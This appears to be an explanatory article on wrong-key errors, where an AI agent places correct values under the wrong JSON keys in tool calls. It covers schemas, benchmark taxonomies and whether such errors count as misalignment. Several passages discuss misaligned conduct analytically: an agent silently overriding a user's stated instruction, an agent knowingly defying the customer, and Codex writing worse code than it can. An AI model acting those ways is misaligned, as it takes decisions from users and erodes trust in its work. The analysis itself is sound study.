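# Wrong-key errors in the tool calls and structured output of AI agents

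## How an agent turns a request into a tool call

A wrong-key error is a mistake in the structured messages that AI agents write: the agent has the right value and puts it under the wrong name. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for instance by searching a database or moving money. The model itself produces nothing but text. When it needs something done it writes a tool call, a structured message in which it names a function and supplies the function's arguments, and ordinary software then runs the function. (OpenAI and Google mostly call this function calling, which means the same thing.)

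Suppose a customer types "Move $200 from savings to checking" to a bank's agent, and the agent has a tool called `transfer(from_account, to_account, amount)`. The agent has to assign each of the three values in the request to one of the tool's three parameters. It can copy every value correctly and still send the money the wrong way if it swaps the two accounts.

### JSON objects, keys and paths

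Most tool calls are in JSON, a text format for structured data. Its basic unit is the object: a pair of curly brackets around any number of entries, each with a key (the entry's name) and a value (the content under that name). In a tool call the keys are the tool's parameter names, so the customer's request becomes:

```json
{
  "from_account": "savings",
  "to_account": "checking",
  "amount": 200
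}
```

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the standard from the internet standards body IETF, provides four simple types of value (strings, numbers, booleans and null) and two types that contain other values (objects and arrays). It defines an object as an unordered collection, so moving the `amount` line to the top doesn't change the object's meaning. Only the key identifies a value's role in a JSON object, whereas many programming languages use position in a call such as `transfer("savings", "checking", 200)`.

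Objects can contain objects. The bank could equally have designed its tool to take this:

```json
{
  "from": {"account": "savings"},
  "to": {"account": "checking"},
  "amount": 200
}
```

The key `account` now occurs twice, so the key alone no longer identifies a single value. That takes a path, the sequence of keys from the top of the object down to the value. Here `from.account` holds "savings" and `to.account` holds "checking". Items in an array have no keys, so a path uses an item's position instead, counting from zero. For example, `line_items[0].unit_price` is the path to the price on the first line of an invoice. In the flat version of the transfer, every path is one key long.

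### What a schema can require

Whoever builds a tool also writes its definition. In the format of Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, a definition has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the keys, types and nesting that an object may have. For the transfer tool it might look like this:

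```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "description": "Moves money between two of the customer's accounts.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from_account": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["savings", "checking"],
        "description": "The account the money leaves"
      },
      "to_account": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["savings", "checking"],
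        "description": "The account the money enters"
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount in US dollars"
      }
    },
    "required": ["from_account", "to_account", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A program can check most of this. `type` sets the kind of value a key may hold, and `enum` lists the values it may take. `required` lists the keys that must be present. Without it, an object may leave out any key, according to the documentation for JSON Schema, the language in which developers write these schemas. An object may also include keys that the schema doesn't list, unless the developer forbids them with the last setting.

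The `description` lines are for the model. A validator, the program that compares an object with its schema, skips them, even though they and the key names are the only parts of the definition that indicate which way the money goes.

Schemas can contain more complex rules than these. In *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, an August 2026 tutorial from the Agentic AI Foundation, Vincent Caldeira builds two versions of a bank-transfer tool. The first states a compliance rule only in the description, saying that transfers above $10,000 need an approval code. The second makes the rule a condition in the schema, so a validator rejects a $12,000 transfer without the code before the bank's software accesses the ledger. The validator can still check only the contents of the call, since it has no access to the customer's sentence.

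Caldeira's tool uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems such as databases and search engines. Since the version of 28 July 2026, MCP tool schemas have followed the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema unless a definition names another, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

### One cycle of the agent

The harness sits between the user and the model. It is the program that runs the model, executes its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the division of labour as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the model determines when and how to call them, but "never runs anything on its own".

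The cycle begins when the harness sends the customer's message and the tool definitions to the model. The model receives both as text. Anthropic puts the definitions in a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI inserts them into the system message in a syntax it has trained the model to use. The model never receives the tool's code, so it has only the key's name, its short description, and what it learned in training about similar names to work out what `from_account` is for.

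The model then either answers in prose or writes a call. It writes a call as it writes any text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it has already written the key `from_account` when it picks the value that follows. Sometimes the model has to infer the values. In the main example of Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a user asks the agent to "Turn the lights down to a romantic level", and the model returns a brightness of 25 and the color temperature "warm", neither of which the user mentioned. For the transfer, the customer's sentence contains every value, so the model only has to put each one under the right key.

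The harness receives the tool's name, the arguments, and an identifier that distinguishes the call from others the model may write at the same time. OpenAI delivers the arguments as a string of JSON text, which the harness has to parse into an object that a program can handle. Malformed JSON fails at this step.

A program then checks the call against the schema. Which program does this depends on the set-up. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server that hosts a tool must validate all of the tool's inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a strict mode, which uses constrained decoding to block tokens that would break the schema while the model is writing. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number 2 and might otherwise receive the word "two".

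When a check fails, the harness can send the error back as the tool's result, for instance a message that the required parameter `location` is missing. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. This can help the agent recover, but only if some program in the cycle can recognise the error.

If the call passes, the harness runs the function. Google's sample code does this in one line, `set_light_values(**tool_call.args)`. The two asterisks make Python pass each value to the parameter whose name matches its key. Python matches them only by name, so if `from_account` contains "checking", the money leaves the checking account.

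Finally, the harness returns the result to the model, with the identifier of the call that produced it. The model may then tell the customer that the transfer is complete, or it may write another call. The harness repeats the cycle until the model stops making calls.

Often one call's result supplies an argument for the next. In the Model Context Protocol specification's shopping cart example, the tool `create_basket` returns the identifier "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model has to copy that string under the key `basket_id` when it calls `add_item`. The July version makes such copying more important because it removed the protocol-level sessions that had let a server link requests out of the model's view. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in the release announcement that explicit identifiers work better than hidden session state, since the model can see them and pass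 them between tools. OpenAI, however, advises developers that if the application already has an order number, its code should supply the number instead of having the model fill it in. Both approaches are reasonable, and a developer may well use each in different places, but each identifier the model has to copy is another value it must place under a key.

### When the JSON object is itself the product

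Models also write JSON that doesn't call a tool. In structured extraction, a developer gives the model a document and a schema, and the model returns the completed object as data. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of an email about a prospective customer, from which the model fills in `name`, `email`, `plan_interest` and `demo_requested`. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* separates the two by purpose, with function calling for connecting a model to tools and data and a response format for structuring the model's answer to the user. In practice the two overlap a little. Anthropic counts output in a guaranteed shape among the good reasons to define a tool, so a developer might define one just to collect the fields of a form.

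The same mistake can occur in extraction. Another of Anthropic's examples is an invoice for two widgets at $150 each and a setup fee of $200, with a total of $500. A model could read all of those figures correctly and still write 200 as the widgets' `unit_price` and 150 as the fee's. The schema requires only a number in each place, so the object passes. Checking the total would reveal this swap, since the lines would now add up to $550, but it would not reveal a swap of two names or two dates.

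A price filed under the wrong key produces a false record, which a bookkeeper or another program may later mistake for the contents of the invoice. A tool call is an instruction, so the harness may act on a wrong key within moments.

### The transfer with its accounts exchanged

The correct call for "Move $200 from savings to checking" is:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "arguments": {
    "from_account": "savings",
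    "to_account": "checking",
    "amount": 200
  }
}
```

With the two accounts exchanged, it becomes:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "arguments": {
    "from_account": "checking",
    "to_account": "savings",
    "amount": 200
  }
}
```

Both calls are schema-valid because each has exactly the required keys, each account key holds a permitted value, and 200 is a number. If the checking account holds at least $200, the bank's software will carry out the exchanged call and report success, so the model receives no error message. The customer ends up with $400 less in checking than the correct transfer would have left.

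A stricter format for the accounts would not distinguish the two calls. In *Why Strict JSON Mode Doesn't Stop Hallucinated Tool Calls*, the developer Gabriel Anhaia describes a version in which both account keys must contain `acc_` followed by ten digits. The agent swaps the customer's account with the recipient's, and both identifiers still fit the pattern.

The same problem can occur outside banking. Anthropic's documentation includes a flight-search tool with the keys `origin` and `destination`, both plain strings, and a user who wants to travel from New York to Paris. A search for flights from Paris to New York would also satisfy the schema. Only the user knows for certain which direction is right, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call.

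## What counts as a wrong-key error

An evaluator can only find a wrong-key error by comparing the model's call with a correct one, the reference call. Here are the two calls for "Move $200 from savings to checking", with the model's accounts exchanged:

| Path | Value in the reference call | Value in the model's call |
|---|---|---|
| `from_account` | "savings" | "checking" |
| `to_account` | "checking" | "savings" |
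| `amount` | 200 | 200 |

Each call is a map that assigns one value to each path. R is the reference's map, and M is the model's. A wrong-key error occurs when R(p) = v for some path p, but v appears in M at a different path q and not at p. In the table, "savings" is misplaced because it belongs at `from_account` but appears only at `to_account`, and "checking" is also misplaced.

The definition also requires that the schema allow the path q, because otherwise the model has invented a key. Each value in the model's call can be matched to only one path in the reference, and values already in the right place are matched first. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) uses this matching rule to score models that rearrange flat records into nested JSON. It reports value preservation, the share of the reference's values that appear anywhere in the output, and value–path binding accuracy,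 the share that appear at the right path. The exchanged transfer would score 100% on preservation and 33% on binding. The gap between the two scores is the share of values that the model kept but put in the wrong place.

### Exchanges, moves and misfiled records

In an exchange, two values trade places, as the accounts do above. Programmers make this mistake too, and software engineers call it an argument-swap bug. *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations* (2026) describes BugProbe, a program that looks for such bugs in code. It often raises false alarms over pairs such as width and height or x and y, because they appear in such similar contexts that the right order is hard to tell from the wrong one. It also misses real swaps when the names are as vague as `a` or `data`.

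A moved value ends up under a key that the reference leaves out. Suppose the bank's tool also has two optional keys for repeated transfers, `start_date` and `end_date`, and the customer wants a monthly transfer that begins on 15 January. The model writes the date under `end_date` and leaves out `start_date`. Both keys are optional, so the call is schema-valid. If `start_date` were required, a validator would reject the call, but it would report a missing key rather than a misplaced date.

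A misfiled record is a group of values that go together to the wrong parent. In the nested version of the transfer tool, the model might write:

```json
{
  "from": {"account": "checking"},
  "to": {"account": "savings"},
  "amount": 200
}
```

Each account name is correctly under a key called `account`, but the mistake is one level up. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a student in Class 1 whose record appears under Class 2 with the name and grade intact. They count such misplaced records separately from records that fall outside the required hierarchy, which a schema can often rule out. Anyone who reports how often this happens has to say whether they are counting values or records. In one of Zhang and colleagues' pooled analyses, 6,293 moved records contained 25,172 misplaced values, because each record had four fields.

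In a spreadsheet with one record per row, exchanging keys means swapping columns and misfiling records means swapping rows. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) reports a test of both. The researchers swapped the entries of two columns and some rows in a table of data from ten sources, then had a language model check the table. The model detected neither swap. It passed 40 wrong cells as correct and cited page numbers to support them.

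### Other errors in the same transfer

Each call below departs from the reference in a different way. The last column shows the result of checking each call against the transfer schema given earlier, which requires all three keys and forbids any others.

| Error | The model's call | Schema-valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | `transfer(from_account="checking", to_account="savings", amount=200)` | Yes |
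| Invented key | `transfer(source_account="savings", to_account="checking", amount=200)` | No |
| Missing key | `transfer(from_account="savings", amount=200)` | No |
| Wrong type | `transfer(from_account="savings", to_account="checking", amount="200")` | No |
| Value found nowhere in the input | `transfer(from_account="savings", to_account="checking", amount=250)` | Yes |
| Wrong tool | `get_balance(account="savings")` | Yes, by that tool's own schema |

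Comparing the paths makes sense only if both calls name the same tool, so a wrong tool has to be ruled out first. A wrong key is then most easily confused with a value that appears nowhere in the input, because a validator accepts both errors. A program that searched the customer's message for each value in the call would not find 250, but it would find both account names, so the exchange would pass this check too.

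In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on the output of models that extract data from images of receipts, forms, invoices and contracts. They called a value faithful if it appeared in the document's recognised text. Models with similar rates of faithfulness still differed substantially in accuracy. The researchers attributed this to differences in how well the models understood the fields, found where each value begins and ends, and chose among several candidates. A value's presence in the source is therefore weak evidence that it is under the right key.

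### Hard cases

Suppose an order has the postcode 10001 for both billing and shipping. Swapping the two values would leave the call identical to the reference, so the swap would be undetectable and harmless. If the model fills in `billing_postcode` but omits `shipping_postcode`, the error is an ordinary missing key. The matching rule already counts the one 10001 in the call as the billing value, so it can't also count as a misplaced shipping value. Without that rule, a naive reading of the definition would make this a wrong-key error, because 10001 belongs under `shipping_postcode` and appears only under another key.

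A model can also write one value under two keys, such as "savings" under both `from_account` and `to_account`. "savings" is in its right place but "checking" is missing, so the call contains a wrong value but no misplaced one. Preservation and binding are both 67%. The cause may well be similar to that of an exchange, but the definition classifies calls by their contents, not their causes. JSON text can also contain the same key twice in one object. Zhang and colleagues keep every copy when they score, and give no credit for a path that has both a right and a wrong value.

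Arrays are harder to score because an item's position is part of its path. If a model lists an invoice's setup fee before its widgets, and the reference lists them in the opposite order, then `line_items[0].unit_price` is 200 instead of 150, and every other value that differs between the two lines also looks misplaced. The order of invoice lines usually doesn't matter, so an evaluator should match the lines before comparing their fields. The order of stops on a delivery route does matter, so reordering them is a real error. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving arrays out of their task.

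Paraphrase makes an exchange harder to recognise. If a traveller wants to fly from New York to Paris, a model might write "Paris" under `origin` and "NYC" under `destination`. An exact comparison finds "Paris" in the wrong place and "New York" nowhere, so it reports one misplaced value and one missing value instead of an exchange. Zhang and colleagues compare exactly, even treating the string "123" as different from the number 123, but their models only have to copy values. For most tool calls, an evaluator would first have to convert different spellings of the same thing to a standard form. A program that simply accepts similar spellings might mistake Newark for New York.

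An agent can also fill the right key with a value from the wrong record. Suppose a customer asks to cancel an order for shoes, and the agent looks up two orders, one for shoes and one for a lamp, then puts the lamp's order number under `order_id`. This isn't a wrong-key error by the definition, because the reference call doesn't contain the lamp's order number at any path. If the task were to write out a record for each order, putting the lamp's number in the shoes' record would be a wrong-key error, because the reference would contain that number in the lamp's record. This boundary is a little arbitrary, but a comparison of two calls can only use what the calls contain.

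Information extraction researchers had separate names for some of these errors before tool calls became common. *Automatic Error Analysis for Document-level Information Extraction* (2022) covers errors in templates, which are records with a fixed set of roles that serve as keys. It has separate categories for a value in the wrong role of the right template, the right role of the wrong template, and the wrong role of the wrong template.

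Finally, some exchanges are harmless. A tool that measures the distance between `city_1` and `city_2` gives the same answer if the two cities are swapped, so scoring against a single reference call would wrongly penalise half of the correct calls. Using more than one reference avoids this. In *TOOLSCAN*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark several acceptable routes to the answer for their 150 requests, and counted value errors against the route closest to the model's.

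### Where published taxonomies put an exchange

ToolScan sorts the errors of tool-using models into seven categories: too few calls, repeated calls, an invented function name, an invented argument name, a wrong argument type, a wrong argument value, and an invalid format. In the exchanged transfer, the function and argument names exist and the argument types are right, so the error would count as "Incorrect Argument Value". This category also includes requesting workplace jokes when the user wanted food jokes, and omitting required arguments.

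Kokane and colleagues use "Incorrect Argument Name" only for names the model made up, though the label sounds like a better fit. In their example, a user wants horror films from 1970 to 2020 with a rating of at least 7. The model gets all three numbers right but writes them under invented keys (`releasestart`, `releaseend` and `imdbrating`) instead of the tool's real names.

Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, test models on tools built from databases, and classify the errors with a script from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their tool calls. The script has eight categories and assigns each failure to the first one that fits, in this order:

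1. output that ignores the required format
2. the wrong number of calls
3. a badly formed call
4. an invented function name
5. the wrong function
6. a missing required parameter
7. an unexpected parameter
8. a value error, meaning any wrong value or type

When two keys have exchanged values, the call passes the script's first seven checks and is recorded as a value error. But if a value has moved to the wrong key and left a required key empty, the script records a missing parameter and stops. The two forms of the same error therefore appear in different columns of the results.

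Most other taxonomies of tool calls would also count an exchange as a wrong value. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) has a category called "parameter key errors", but it covers only omitted and irrelevant keys, so an exchange would fall under "parameter value errors". *BioTool* (2026), on biomedical tools, defines a wrong value as an incorrect value under a correct argument name. Its example is a model that chose "blastp" instead of "tblastn" as the mode of a sequence-search program. That error reflects a gap in the model's knowledge of biology or of the program, and shares little with an exchange except the label. *ComplexFuncBench* (2025), *PluginEval* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) each have a general category for incorrect values and none for misplaced ones. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) list five parameter failures, of which an exchange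 would probably be "task deviation". Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, merged over sixty error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, and their account of tool errors does not mention misplaced values.

One exception is UNIKIE-BENCH, in which Ji and colleagues include a category for "field interpretation errors", where the model finds a relevant value in the document but assigns it to the wrong field. They separate these errors from misread characters, text taken from the wrong part of the page, and made-up values. One of their examples is a net total placed under the key for the gross amount. The category is somewhat broader than wrong-key errors, because the net total may not belong under any key if the schema never asks for it. In another example, which they describe as confusing quantities with unit prices, a model reads "1 @ 6.50" on a café receipt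 and enters all of it as the quantity. No field in the reference would contain that string, so the definition here would treat it as a wrong value. Ji and colleagues don't report counts for any of these categories, so their taxonomy, though the closest to the definition here, doesn't show how common wrong-key errors are.

*From Text to Voice* (2026), which tests models on spoken requests, includes "misassigned arguments" among its schema errors and has a separate category for wrong values. Values swapped between two keys would presumably count as a schema error there, although a validator would accept the call. Two teams could therefore score the same calls and disagree about whether the model's weakness is in values or in structure.

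### What the value category hides

The value category is often the largest. *Agent Seer* (2026) assigns each record with faulty arguments to its weakest aspect, and 223 of the 360 records fall under value accuracy, against 11 under name accuracy. An exchange uses only correct names, so it could be among the 223, and the totals don't show how many exchanges there are. The low count for name accuracy therefore doesn't establish that models seldom get a key wrong. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) also finds that most models consistently make incorrect-value errors, but it doesn't divide them further.

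The same uncertainty affects extraction. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models whose output satisfied the schema more than 97% of the time still got between 17% and 31% of values wrong. Some of these errors may be misreadings, and others may be correct readings placed in the wrong field. A developer would want to know which, because misreading an invoice and confusing two keys need different fixes.

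The size of the value category isn't even a reliable upper limit on the number of wrong-key errors, because an error that leaves a required key empty can be counted as a missing parameter. Evaluators who have kept their reference calls and the models' calls could count wrong-key errors with a short script that checks, for each wrong or missing value, whether the correct value appears under another key.

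## Whether a wrong key is a failure to follow the user's intent

Most taxonomies count the exchanged transfer as an incorrect value, which makes it sound like a defect in the call. The customer would probably put it differently: they asked the bank to move money one way, and the bank moved it the other way. The argument for the customer's description has four premises:

1. The request gives each value a role. "Move $200 from savings to checking" makes savings the account that pays and checking the account that receives.
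2. The tool's keys encode those roles. Whichever account is under `from_account` pays.
3. A call with a value under another key therefore asks for a different action.
4. An agent that carries out a different action has failed the request, however well formed its call is.

If all four are true, a wrong-key error is a failure to follow the user's intent. The first three hold for the transfer, but each has exceptions that limit the conclusion. The fourth depends on what it means to follow an intent, which researchers have defined in different ways.

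### Requests that leave a role open

The request "Move $200 between my accounts" doesn't specify a direction. Until the customer chooses one, there is no reference call, so neither arrangement of the accounts is a wrong-key error. An agent that picks a direction is guessing and should probably ask instead.

OpenAI takes roughly this view in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to respond to unclear intent with a robust answer or a safe guess, stating their assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. Agents were to err on the side of caution and keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. OpenAI also warned against asking too much, since users who have to confirm every trivial action may start to approve everything automatically. A customer who approves everything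 automatically would also approve an exchanged transfer.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) suggests that an assistant decide whether to ask by considering how important the decision is to the user, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. One way to combine these is to ask whenever p × L > c, where p is the probability that the guess is wrong, L is the user's loss if it is wrong, and c is the burden of the interruption. If an agent is 90% sure of a transfer's direction and a mistake would cause a $30 overdraft fee, the expected loss is $3, and most people would rather answer a short question. For "Move $200 from savings to checking", p is close to zero, so the question would only be a nuisance.

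So the argument applies only to requests that make the roles clear. Many do so without words like "from" and "to". For example, "Pay Dana back the $40 she lent me" makes it clear that the user is paying Dana, provided that the model can infer this from how loans work.

A user can also state the roles wrongly. Suppose a customer says that the rent payment is about to bounce because checking is nearly empty, then types "Move $200 from checking to savings". A call that follows those words puts every value under the literally correct key, but the customer almost certainly meant the opposite. For apparent mistakes, OpenAI advised leaning towards asking for confirmation before any costly action. If the agent silently reversed the accounts instead, the customer might well be satisfied, but an evaluator who wrote the reference call from the words alone would mark an exchange. The first premise should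 therefore be about the roles the user meant, for which the words are usually good but not conclusive evidence.

### Keys with unclear names

Suppose a shop's refund tool has two keys, `payer` and `recipient`, with no descriptions. The customer paid for the order, but the shop pays the refund. A model could take `payer` to mean the person who paid for the order and put the customer there, and the tool would charge the customer a second time. The model interpreted the request correctly and its reading of the key was defensible, so much of the fault lies with the developer who chose the name.

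The customer can't do much about this. According to OpenAI's 2025 Spec, users may not even know that the messages containing a tool's documentation exist. Asking the customer wouldn't help either. The customer would say yes to "Shall I refund the $80 to your card?", but that answer wouldn't clarify what `payer` means. The developer could explain the key, but is not normally part of the conversation.

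The second premise still holds if it is about the tool's code rather than the model's understanding. The software charges whoever is under `payer`, whatever the developer had in mind, so the key has a definite role and the call is a request for a charge. The customer still doesn't get the refund. The objection does change who failed, because the failure is now that of the agent as a whole, including its tool definitions, and perhaps not of the model.

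A developer can test this by renaming the keys, say to `refund_from` and `refund_to`, and running the same requests again. If the model stops swapping them, the names were at least part of the cause. That doesn't entirely excuse the model, because a careful programmer would have looked for documentation before using an unexplained `payer` key in a refund tool.

A wrong description is worse than a missing one. If a developer describes `from_account` as the account the money enters, a model that follows the description will send the money the wrong way. An evaluator who wrote the reference call from the same description would mark the model's call correct. Reading the description more carefully would not reveal that it contradicts the code.

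### Tools that treat two keys alike

The third premise is false for symmetric tools, such as the one that measures the distance between two cities, so it must be limited to tools that treat the two keys differently.

A call with two keys exchanged can produce the right total and still not do what the user wanted. Suppose a customer orders 3 items at $5 each and the model exchanges `quantity` and `unit_price`. The total is still $15, but the warehouse sends five items instead of three. To tell whether an exchange matters, a developer has to compare everything the two calls do that the user might care about.

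### An assistant that tries and errs

If the request is clear, the keys have good names and the tool treats them differently, an agent that swaps the accounts has done something the customer didn't want. It may still have been aligned with the customer under Christiano's definition.

Christiano calls an AI A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He means this as a statement about A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. A human assistant who tries their hardest can still misunderstand an instruction or miss a bad side effect of an action. Teaching them more would make them a better assistant, but in Christiano's terms it wouldn't make them more aligned.

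In one of Christiano's examples, A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. In the philosophical terms Christiano uses, A is trying to do what H wants *de dicto*, meaning that its aim is "whatever H wants", but not *de re*, meaning the particular thing H wants. He counts A as aligned. Exchanging the two accounts in a transfer may be an even milder error. A had a false belief about H, but the agent may have understood the customer perfectly and gone wrong only when writing the call, like an assistant who knows that H wants oranges and picks up the wrong bag.

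Christiano leaves such errors out for practical reasons. He thinks they are much less urgent than the problem of what AI systems are trying to do, and probably need totally different techniques. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called the property "intent alignment". His stereotypical bad case was an AI that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Swapping two accounts is a clerical mistake by comparison. Christiano also concedes that a broader definition would be defensible and that his own is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI.

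### Intent as behaviour

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the language model GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences to produce InstructGPT. Their stated aim was a model that acts in accordance with the user's intention, a definition that can be applied without knowing the model's motives. They included explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and not being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful.

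To measure this, they hired about 40 contractors, who read each prompt, tried to infer what its writer wanted, and skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. The contractors ranked the models' outputs and answered yes-or-no questions about them, including whether the output failed to follow the correct instruction or task. Someone comparing "Move $200 from savings to checking" with the exchanged call would have to answer yes, without having to work out what the model was trying to do.

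The researchers acknowledge that the contractors didn't write most of the prompts, so what they inferred could differ from what the user meant. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. These problems probably matter less for a transfer with an explicit direction than for a short story. Still, Ouyang and colleagues were studying written answers, and data extraction accounted for only 1.9% of the prompts they categorised, so applying their definition to tool calls extends it.

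Following intent in this sense depends on more than ability. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so the two definitions need not be competing views. His describes a problem for researchers to work on, and they can score models against the InstructGPT definition.

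Recent work on agents also uses alignment terms to describe behaviour. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of misalignment in 20,574 real coding sessions, classes a failure as instruction-level if the agent didn't do what the developer explicitly asked, intention-level if it didn't infer what the developer meant, or both. The exchanged transfer would be an instruction-level failure, because the customer stated the direction. If the customer had said only that checking was nearly empty and asked for $200 to be moved, sending it out of checking would be an intention-level failure. Neither label depends on the agent's aims. Similarly, calling an argument that departs from the request "parameter-level misalignment" needn't imply anything about those aims.

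### A test for whether the model could have done better

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, offers something in between. It calls a model intent misaligned if the model outputs B when the user would prefer A, and two conditions hold:

- the model is capable of outputting A
- the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B

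Capability here includes abilities that the model doesn't normally show, if researchers can bring them out by rewording the prompt or by fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used.

Codex met these conditions in some cases. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, the model tended to write worse code than it could, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but didn't solve the problem. A similar experiment for tool calls would put a few transfers with swapped accounts earlier in the conversation and measure whether the model then swapped accounts more often. If it did, lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the errors.

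Taken literally, the Codex conditions for intent misalignment cover many wrong-key errors. Suppose a model writes a transfer correctly in 99 of 100 attempts and swaps the two accounts in the other, though it can always say which account the customer wants to debit. It can make the right call and tell the two directions apart, so the one swap counts as intent misaligned. A tired bank clerk's slip would also count, so the conditions seem too broad to support a conclusion about what the model is aiming at. Meeting them does establish that the model had everything it needed to satisfy the request, so inability is a weak excuse for the error.

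### The standards the companies set

OpenAI's 2025 Spec separated misaligned goals from execution errors. Misaligned goals included misunderstanding the task, such as when a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. An execution error was a mistake by an assistant that may have understood the task, such as giving the wrong dosage for a medication. A model that knew which way the money should go but still swapped the accounts would have made an execution error. This is fairly close to Christiano's distinction between aim and competence, except that OpenAI classed misunderstandings as misaligned goals, while Christiano counts them as honest errors.

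The current Spec, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, has a different structure. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and explains that models need to do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), another of the values, care, includes doing work that people can rely on. An exchanged transfer would seem to violate the value of care even if nobody doubted what the model was trying to do.

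The new Spec also limits how far a model may go in working out what users want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the Spec's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. An agent that silently reversed the accounts for the customer whose rent was about to bounce would be trying to help, and Christiano's definition would count it as aligned. But OpenAI wants the model to raise the problem and let the customer decide.

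Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has also merged misaligned goals and execution errors into one category, failures originating with GPT. He would have kept them separate. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which he says emphasises character and virtue.

The table applies each of these standards to three agents that all write the same exchanged call.

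| Standard | The agent misread the request | The agent understood it and misplaced the accounts | The agent knowingly defied the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Fails the user's intent | Fails the user's intent | Fails the user's intent |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* | Misaligned if it could have read the request correctly | Misaligned if it could have written the right call | Misaligned |
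| OpenAI, 2025 Spec | Misaligned goals | Execution error | Misaligned goals |
| OpenAI, 2026 Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it | Failure originating with GPT | Failure originating with GPT | Failure originating with GPT |

The fourth premise is therefore true if following an intent means doing what the user meant, and the argument then succeeds when the request fixes the roles and the tool treats the keys differently. The premise is false if following an intent means trying to do what the user meant, because an agent can try and still write the wrong call. The first, behavioural sense is better for tool calls because it can be checked against a reference call and matches the customer's complaint.

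### Who has to fix the error

Whether a wrong key is called a misaligned goal or an execution error matters mainly because OpenAI's 2025 Spec recommended different remedies for the two. For misaligned goals, it recommended that the assistant work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent, and ask questions as appropriate. For execution errors, it recommended that the assistant limit the damage by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, avoiding errors of fact and reasoning, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

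Asking the user to confirm a request may not prevent a wrong-key error. Suppose the agent asks, "Do you want to move $200 from savings to checking?" The customer says yes, and the agent writes a call with the two accounts swapped. The agent based its question on its understanding of the request, which was already correct. A more useful confirmation would come from code that reads the finished call and displays "$200 will leave checking", so that the customer could see the mistake before the money moved.

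This is a good reason to regret the merged category, as Mowshowitz does. One argument for merging is that the call is identical in all three columns of the table, so someone who has only the log can't tell which kind of failure it was. A developer could ask the model separately which account the customer wanted to debit. "Checking" would suggest that the model misread the request, and "savings" would suggest a slip in writing the call. The answer is only a clue, since a model may read a sentence correctly when asked directly and incorrectly in the middle of a longer task.

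Responsibility for fixing a wrong key depends on its cause. If the request left the choice open, the agent should have asked, and the model's developer can train it to ask more often. If the keys were unclear, the tool developer should rename them. If both the request and the keys were clear, the model's developer has to reduce the error rate, and the harness developer has to catch the errors until that rate is negligible. The user isn't responsible for any of these fixes, but may be the only person who notices that something went wrong.

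Users have some control over one safeguard. In September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a principle on controlling side effects, under which agents should minimise irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 Spec has moved this principle from the root level, which no user or developer can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. A customer who tells the agent to be less cautious may unknowingly give up some protection against misplaced values.

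### Whether an exchange is evidence about a model's goals

If "misaligned" can mean either that a model did the wrong thing or that it wanted something else, a count of wrong-key errors could easily pass for a measure of bad intentions. A single exchange is very weak evidence of those, even if no program altered the call after the model wrote it. Its weight depends on a ratio:

P(exchange | the agent has an aim of its own) ÷ P(exchange | the agent is trying to help)

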